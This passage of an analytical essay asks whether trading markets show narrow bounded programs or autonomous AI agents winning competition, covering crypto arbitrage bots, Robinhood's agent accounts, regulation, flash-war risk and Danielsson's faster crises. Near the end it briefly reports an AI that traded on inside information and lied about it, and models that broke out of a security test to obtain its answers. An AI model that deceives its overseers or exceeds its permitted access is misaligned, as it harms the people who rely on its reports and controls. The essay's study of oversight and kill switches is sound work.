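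Suppose a token costs $100 on one of these exchanges and $103 on another. A program that buys 100 tokens on the cheaper exchange and sells them on the other gains $300. Rival programs detect the same gap and bid up their fees to trade first. If the bidding stops at $290, the winner keeps $10 and whoever assembles the block gets the $290. Daian and colleagues described these bidding contests in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019) and found that the programs also competed on network speed, much as high-frequency traders do.

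Qin, Zhou and Gervais (2021), in *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value*, estimated that such programs made about $540 million over 32 months. They counted three activities:

- trading on price gaps between exchanges;
- buying the collateral of borrowers whose loans were no longer safe, at a discount;
- "sandwiching", or buying just before somebody else's large purchase and selling just after it.

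Each of these is a narrow, repetitive job. The researchers also designed a program that copies any profitable pending transaction it detects, replacing the original trader's address with its own. They estimated that it could have earned about $35 million over the same period without understanding the trades it copied.

In a market where almost nothing was forbidden, simple and narrow programs earned a lot of money. This is good evidence that narrowness pays in races, as firms on ordinary exchanges have also found. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, because the researchers looked for particular patterns of trading and their total would miss profits earned in other ways. Their data also end in 2021, before anyone could buy a capable language-model agent.

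The blockchain itself can also limit losses. A program can combine a purchase and a sale into a single transaction that cancels unless it ends with a profit, so a failed attempt costs little more than a fee. Some lenders will advance millions of dollars without collateral because the loan also cancels if the borrower doesn't repay it within the same transaction, which protects the lender without a regulator.

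### Crypto exchanges and their limits

Larger crypto exchanges run order books like those of stock exchanges, and many have operated offshore with little supervision. They still limit their customers, because customers who borrow to trade can lose more than their account holds. The usual protection is automatic liquidation, in which the exchange closes a position once the customer's money no longer covers the risk.

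An exchange's limits on traders work as long as the exchange wants to enforce them. FTX, a large offshore exchange, collapsed in November 2022 owing its customers billions of dollars. Its co-founder Gary Wang testified at the 2023 trial of its chief executive that FTX's code let Alameda Research, a trading firm under the same ownership, withdraw more money than it had. The owners had exempted their own firm from a limit that ordinary customers faced. A regulator inspecting the exchange's controls might have found the exemption, but customers had no way to see it.

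Language-model agents have also traded in crypto markets with more freedom than the leading trading firms allow. Most of them lost money, both in Alpha Arena and in the memecoin accounts that Barton and colleagues studied. So far, agents that chose their own trades have done badly even where the law did not restrict their autonomy.

### Brokers open accounts to AI agents

The brokerage app Robinhood brought similar agents to the US stock market in 2026. From 27 May, its customers could connect an AI agent of their choice and let it trade from a separate account holding only the money they put there (Robinhood, 2026). The agent can devise a strategy and carry it out without asking about each trade. Robinhood states in its disclosures that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents, and that customers bear all the risk.

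By late September, customers had opened more than 150,000 of these accounts, and agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day, according to Robinhood (2026). That is at most about 200 uses per account a day, and not every use is a trade, since looking up a share price also counts. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that the company was also introducing a simpler version for its roughly 29 million customers, who would choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and instruct it in plain English.

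In this version, the customer approves each trade unless they turn that setting off. Loops, a feature that Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* still listed as coming soon in October, will let an agent follow a standing instruction around the clock. A customer who switched off approvals and told the agent to keep looking for profitable trades would have something close to a persistent goal-pursuing agent, with a cap on the money it could lose. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent that a customer connects can read the records of all the customer's Robinhood accounts but trade in only one.

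Robinhood's launch is strong evidence that US law does not forbid autonomous strategies, but weak evidence that they are profitable, since the company has published no figures for the agents' profits. Robinhood earns money when its customers trade, whether or not they gain. Customers may also use an agent because it is convenient or fun, but those are not reasons for a trading firm to risk its capital.

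Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* reports that Webull, Public.com, eToro and Coinbase also offer related services, but long-established brokers such as Schwab do not. It attributes the older brokers' slowness to fear of risk and questions about regulation. Legal uncertainty can therefore hold firms back even where no rule forbids a product.

### What regulators have said about agents

US regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI agents instead of writing new ones. In December 2025, FINRA's *GenAI* listed the dangers of agents, including that they might act without human approval, exceed their authority or pursue a badly designed reward. It suggested that firms consider where to put a "human in the loop" but did not require one. In January 2026, FINRA executive Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* included "trade execution agents", which devise strategies and carry out trades,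 among the types of agent that brokers were beginning to explore. Ruppert added that the list created no new requirements.

Existing rules can still discourage a firm from using agents without meaningful human oversight. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a law firm's advice to brokers and investment advisers, warned that doing so creates significant risk under the SEC's and FINRA's current framework. A broker's general duty to supervise its business may therefore restrain it where the market access rule does not.

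In May 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms remain responsible for the tools they use, but that the SEC "will not dictate which models firms must use". He was speaking for himself, not for the whole commission.

In June, a group of House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) asked the SEC what protections it required for agentic trading, whether using a customer's own agent reduced the broker's duties, and whether agents trained on similar data might trade alike and make markets less stable. They wanted answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), reported finding no public reply by 13 August. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) reported in July that the SEC and the CFTC were both developing frameworks for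 governing AI, so the rules may still change.

### Reasons that need no regulator

A firm that trades with its own money has an obvious reason to restrict its programs, and so do those who lend to a fund or guarantee its trades. In August 2007, years before either set of rules, lenders' limits forced some hedge funds to cut their positions. The EU standards now require firms that guarantee other firms' trades to set position limits for those clients, but guarantors would want such limits anyway.

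Firms also limit their trading systems to avoid liability. A firm whose software causes a loss can expect claims from clients and trading partners, which is one reason Man Group is cautious. This motive depends on the general law of contract and negligence, which would exist without any rule on algorithms. Robinhood has tried to pass the risk to its customers, and Roberts notes that nobody yet knows who would be liable if an agent went wrong.

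Firms also restrict programs to be able to find faults and explain decisions, which is partly why JPMorgan dropped its neural network for currency trading. Ordinary currency trades fall outside both the market access rule and the EU standards, though a large bank also answers to other supervisors.

Traders in St. Clair's November 2026 article raised concerns about rogue agents and human relationships. These concerns are also commercial, because a rogue agent loses its employer's money and clients can take their business elsewhere.

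### Profit or law?

There is fairly strong evidence that trading programs are narrow because narrow programs are profitable. Firms built them before the rules existed, and blockchain traders built them with hardly any rules. The law never required narrow programs, and no regulator told market makers to plan only as far as the market close or told Optiver to write faster code.

The law is a bigger reason for limits outside the program. Firms with a lot of their own money at stake already had many of these limits, but naked access shows that some traders would give them up for speed, and FTX shows that an unsupervised owner may remove them. Without rules, the best-run firms would probably operate much as they do now, while the others would take more risks at their brokers' and customers' expense.

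Human control over changes to strategy is the hardest case, and it matters most to the dispute between Drexler and Gwern. US firms keep people in charge of these changes although the market access rule doesn't require it, which suggests the reason is profit or caution. But until recently no software could have done the research, so we can't tell whether firms would keep human approval once an agent could choose strategies better than a committee.

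If firms have people approve trading programs only because the law requires it, the practice should disappear first where the law is weakest. The most likely place is a firm that trades cryptocurrencies with its owners' money, because it has no clients to answer to and usually no regulator that must see its approvals. Its programs could test and install their own replacements within hours, in a market that never closes. Outsiders could see many of the firm's trades on the blockchain, but could not tell from those trades whether a person had approved the program.

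## How far do markets resemble open-ended competition among AI systems?

Even a crypto exchange that no regulator supervises decides which orders its customers can send, matches them by known rules and closes the accounts of those who run out of money. The exchange therefore imposes many of the limits on a trading program, whatever the program's owner does. Armies, hackers and rival companies compete with no exchange between them, and people who worry about competition among AI systems usually have such contests in mind.

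### Seven differences

The last column of the table gives a judgement on whether each difference makes bounded systems or agents do better in trading than they would elsewhere.

| Feature | Trading | War | Cyberattack | Rivalry between companies | Trading favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of moves | Sending and cancelling orders | Almost anything physically possible | Whatever the target's software and staff let through | Products, prices, hiring, lawsuits | Bounded systems |
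| Feedback | Seconds to days, in money | Months or years, often disputed | Quick for attackers, slow for defenders | Months or years, partly in money | Either |
| Cost of stopping | Low for small positions | Possibly defeat | Lost service | Lost customers | Bounded systems |
| Attacks on rivals' systems | Illegal | Expected | The whole contest | Illegal, though spying happens | Either |
| Who enforces the rules | Exchanges and regulators | Nobody above the states | Police, who often can't reach the attacker | Courts and regulators | Bounded systems |
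| Reversing results | Sometimes possible, and money can compensate | Impossible for deaths | Impossible for stolen data | Partly possible | Agents |
| Worst loss | Usually the firm's capital | A country, or more | Hospitals or power grids out of action | Bankruptcy | Agents |

A trading program's narrow range of actions makes it easy to limit, because every order passes through a single point where a check can stop it. In war, an enemy can do something nobody listed in advance, and a system restricted to a fixed list of actions may lose to one that invents new ones.

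Trading firms can also usually stop at little cost. A market maker that holds 1,000 shares when the half-spread is one cent can sell them for about $10 less than they are worth, then stay out of the market as long as it likes. A firm with billions of dollars of unwanted shares loses far more, as Knight did. But an army that switches off its air defences to look for a bug may lose the base they protect. Someone who had studied only trading would therefore overestimate how willing competitors in other fields are to switch off their systems.

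Quick, clear feedback in trading lets people judge a program by its results and replace it, without having to trust its reasoning. But learning agents need the same kind of feedback, so trading was a likely place for them to win early if they were going to do so anywhere. As far as anyone can tell, the leading firms don't use them, which is somewhat stronger evidence against an early advantage for agents than it would be in a field with vague goals.

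Attacks on rivals' systems could also favour either bounded or autonomous AI. An enemy who finds a weakness in a fixed program can exploit it until somebody repairs the program, which is a reason to want a system that adapts. But an agent with wide powers is more valuable to a hijacker. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015) points out that an enemy would have to replicate a remotely piloted aircraft's controls to steal it, whereas they would only have to change the high-level orders of an autonomous one.

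The last two features make trading better suited to agents than war is. A trading firm can let software experiment because a failed experiment costs only money. If firms still keep their programs bounded, armies have even more reason to do so. But a country that expects to lose a war may accept a risk that no trading firm would.

### From flash crash to flash war

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, uses trading as a warning in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the think tank CNAS. The report starts from Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents may be rare but are inevitable in the long run if the parts of a system interact in ways nobody can fully predict and one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in.

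Scharre argues that competition adds to the danger. Opponents keep their algorithms secret, so nobody can test how the algorithms will interact. An opponent can also exploit a program's predictable behavior, as Sarao did with his fake orders. Because copies of the same weapon share the same flaws, a whole fleet could fail at once, whereas thousands of soldiers are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

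Competition may leave countries with less control over their forces even if none of them wants that. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States should do if its rivals' machines made faster decisions, even bad ones. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) describes the problem as a security dilemma, in which each country's attempt to make itself safer makes the others less safe. They all automate further and end up with no advantage over one another and less control over their forces. High-frequency traders who all double their speed are in much the same position, since they still compete for the same profits.

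Haste can also weaken testing. Under pressure to meet a schedule, the US V-22 aircraft programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

Scharre fears a "flash war" that escalates faster than people can control it. After 2010, US regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast. According to the CNAS report, a handful trip on an average day, and more than 1,000 did on one day in August 2015. Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) notes that battlefields have no such safeguard. Missile strikes also can't be reversed the way exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades of the flash crash.

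The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania urges military leaders to learn from financial regulators' response, and Defense One proposed "human circuit breakers", people who halt a weapon when it begins to fail. This would help against faults in one's own weapons but would do less to stop an escalating battle, because a trading halt stops everyone at once, while an army that pauses alone gives its enemy an opening. A software kill switch also needs a working communications link, which an enemy can jam.

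### How well does the warning hold up?

The comparison with trading is closest where deciding takes up most of the delay. If a country needs ten minutes to decide on a strike and its missiles then fly for thirty, an instant decision would cut the total by only a quarter, while removing a person from a fast trade can make it thousands of times faster. Cyberattacks, which have no flight time, are much more like trading.

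Defence against missiles falls in between. A missile travelling at the speed of sound covers 30 kilometres in about 90 seconds. A sailor who needs 15 seconds to assess each target could check six at most, so a ship facing twenty needs automatic defences. Navies and armies have had them since at least the 1980s, as Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours. People choose when to turn on the automatic mode, and the machine then shoots down whatever it identifies as a threat. The system is bounded even though this is one of the most dangerous kinds of competition, which fits Drexler's forecast that people will hand over fast tactical actions and keep the rest. Scharre expects machine control to spread much further, but says this might take several decades.

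Armies also have their own reasons to keep people involved. Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* cites the danger that fast autonomous weapons will kill friendly troops before anyone can intervene. Political leaders may weigh the risks differently. According to Lawfare, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "speed wins" in military AI and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment between people and AI.

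Keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence system mistook a British Tornado for a missile. The system needed a person's approval to fire, and the operator gave it, killing the Tornado's crew. An Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Gwern expects the same of human overseers. Nine days later, a Patriot killed a US Navy pilot. People could at least halt the system after each mistake.

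Drexler considers the argument that military competition will force people to give up strategic control "surprisingly weak". He expects people to combine slow planning with fast action, as in US nuclear strategy, which planners revised over decades and which still allows for an immediate counterstrike.

How well a plan of that kind works depends on how well its designers foresaw events. In September 1983, satellites in a new Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for the launch of five US missiles. Doctrine required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack, but he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and reported a malfunction instead. Scharre concludes that a machine would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. But he also thinks AI could help in such a crisis. If software could confirm or dismiss a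 warning in one minute instead of ten, leaders would have nine more minutes to think.

### Danielsson's faster crises

Scharre worries that war will become like trading, while Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, worries that finance will become harder to stop. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use game theory to argue that AI will amplify old weaknesses in the financial system, such as heavy borrowing, and make crises faster and more severe.

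When bad news arrives, a bank can "run", by selling assets and calling in loans, or it can "stay". Suppose its losses would be as follows:

| | Other banks stay | Other banks run |
|---|---|---|
| This bank stays | $0 | $2 billion |
| This bank runs | $100 million | $500 million |

If *p* is the chance that the other banks run, running costs the bank an average of 100 + 400*p* million dollars, and staying costs an average of 2,000*p* million. The bank should therefore run whenever *p* is above one in sixteen. The other banks face the same choice, so a fairly small fear of a crisis can be enough to cause one.

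In a financial crisis, whoever sells first gets the best prices. When the investment fund Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while the slower Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura lost $2.87 billion, according to Danielsson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. Danielsson expects AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. This is a real difficulty for Drexler, who expects strategic decisions to be less urgent than tactical ones. A bank's survival can depend on whether it sells, and in such a crisis it might have only minutes to decide.

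Danielsson also argues that AI will be least reliable when banks need it most. A financial firm seeks profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and on the remaining day cares mainly about survival. He estimates that there is one crisis every 43 years, so a system that learns from past data has very few examples of what matters on that day, yet its good record on ordinary days leads people to trust it. The public record of trading programs also comes mostly from ordinary days, so it too provides little evidence about crises.

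Danielsson also doesn't think a kill switch would solve the problem. In *AI and financial stability* (2025), he points out that once a bank depends on AI to function, switching the AI off may do more damage than leaving it on. A market maker can stop without much loss, but a bank that has to make payments all day can't.

He proposes that central banks commit in advance to lending or buying under fixed conditions, so that help arrives as fast as the crisis. If such a promise limited the loss from staying to $600 million, the bank in the example would run only if it thought the chance of others running was above one in two. A badly designed promise would encourage banks to take more risk, because they could count on a rescue.

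Some evidence suggests that AI will follow the crowd less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied mostly on their own information instead of copying others, and made rational decisions 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for people, according to Blockworks' *Thursday Links*. But the researchers could induce the models to herd by telling them to maximise profit. In a bank run, copying others can also be rational, so more rational systems might withdraw their money sooner.

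Danielsson's forecast remains untested. He notes that people still make most decisions in much of finance, and that AI would calm a crisis if it stayed in the market. Some of the bankers who dealt with Archegos acted quickly and others slowly, without AI agents making their decisions.

### Are markets a hard test?

One could argue that success in trading is stronger evidence for bounded systems than success elsewhere. Minsky thinks that mastering trading would take general intelligence, and rival traders study one another and profit from any weakness they find. If bounded systems do well there, they should do well in easier settings.

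This is convincing for work that has a clear result and no determined enemy, such as planning deliveries. It is much less convincing for war or cyberattack, because acting in a market is easy even though predicting it is hard. A rival is allowed to trade against a program's habits but not to break into its servers, bribe its engineers or cut its cables. The program therefore has to forecast very well but hardly ever has to deal with unexpected events outside the order book.

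Some contests in finance allow a wide range of moves, and people still run those. In a hostile takeover of a rival, for example, a company may buy some shares, win over the largest shareholders, arrange loans, promise the government that factories will stay open and wait a year for the rival's directors to change their minds. The rival can sue, look for a friendlier buyer or persuade its shareholders to hold out for more.

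Feedback is slow as well. Suppose 60% of a skilled buyer's takeovers turn out well, compared with 50% of an unskilled buyer's. Telling them apart with a t-statistic of 2 would take about 100 takeovers, or 50 years at two a year. A firm can't run 500 takeover strategies and replace the worst 100 each year, as it might with trading programs. Investors who hold shares for years have a milder version of this problem.

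The people who run these campaigns are persistent, goal-pursuing agents, though human. So in finance, bounded programs have taken over work with few possible moves and quick results, while persistent agents still do the work with many possible moves and slow results. The success of bounded programs in fast trading is little reason to expect them to win a long war.

This doesn't mean AI agents will take over the slow work. Drexler would expect AI services to value the target company, draft the offer and suggest tactics while people stay in charge. So far, nobody has shown in public that an AI agent can run such a campaign better. Slow finance will be a better test of the dispute than fast trading, but the results will take longer.

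### Far more capable AI

Some lessons from trading don't depend on how intelligent the software is. A program that has 43 nanoseconds to respond has no time for complex reasoning. A far more capable AI would also use simple programs when competing at that speed, though it might choose and revise them by itself.

Limits outside the program are less certain to hold. A cap on order size works however capable the program is, provided every order is checked against it. But Danielsson warns that AI can search a fixed rulebook for loopholes and find, for example, ways to borrow that the rules don't count as borrowing. He also cites an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which an AI told to obey securities law and maximise profit traded on inside information and then lied about it. He adds that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into another company's systems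 to get the test's answers. The models had a narrow task but could take a wide range of actions.

Trading also can't show what happens when one competitor is far ahead. A lead in trading tends to shrink as rivals copy the leader, whereas a country with a big enough military lead could disarm its rivals and end the contest. Drexler distinguishes "supercapabilities", which are enormous by today's standards, from "superpowers", which a system has only if others lack them. He expects defenders with advanced AI to be able to hold off a dangerous agent because they could have far greater resources. That depends on the defenders getting such AI first, or not much later.

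### What carries over

| Conclusion from trading | Does it apply elsewhere? |
|---|---|
| Where reaction time decides the outcome, people hand individual actions to machines | Yes, as missile defence shows |
| A simple program with too much access can do enormous damage | Yes |
| Programs that are safe separately can cause harm together | Yes |
| Limits outside a program can contain it | Only if every action passes through a check that the program can't alter or evade, and the owner can afford to stop it |
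| Replacing bounded programs can do the work of an agent that revises itself | Only if results arrive quickly and one defeat isn't fatal |
| Pressure to perform makes systems simpler | Only where time or computing power is very short |
| Halts and cancellations limit the damage | Not without an authority that all sides obey |
| Competition leaves strategic decisions to people | Unknown, because trading firms have not yet had software that could clearly make them better |

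Competition between companies comes closest to meeting the conditions in the middle rows. Companies can usually survive a failed product, courts restrain the worst attacks, and a shop that lets software set prices can check every price. But results often take months to appear, so companies would replace their programs more slowly than trading firms do.

Network defence meets fewer of these conditions. A company can limit what its own defensive software does, but not the attacker's, and it may not learn for months that a defence has failed. War meets the fewest. An army can limit what its weapons do, but it has to keep them working while an enemy tries to jam, deceive or capture them, and it may not survive long enough to replace the ones that fail.
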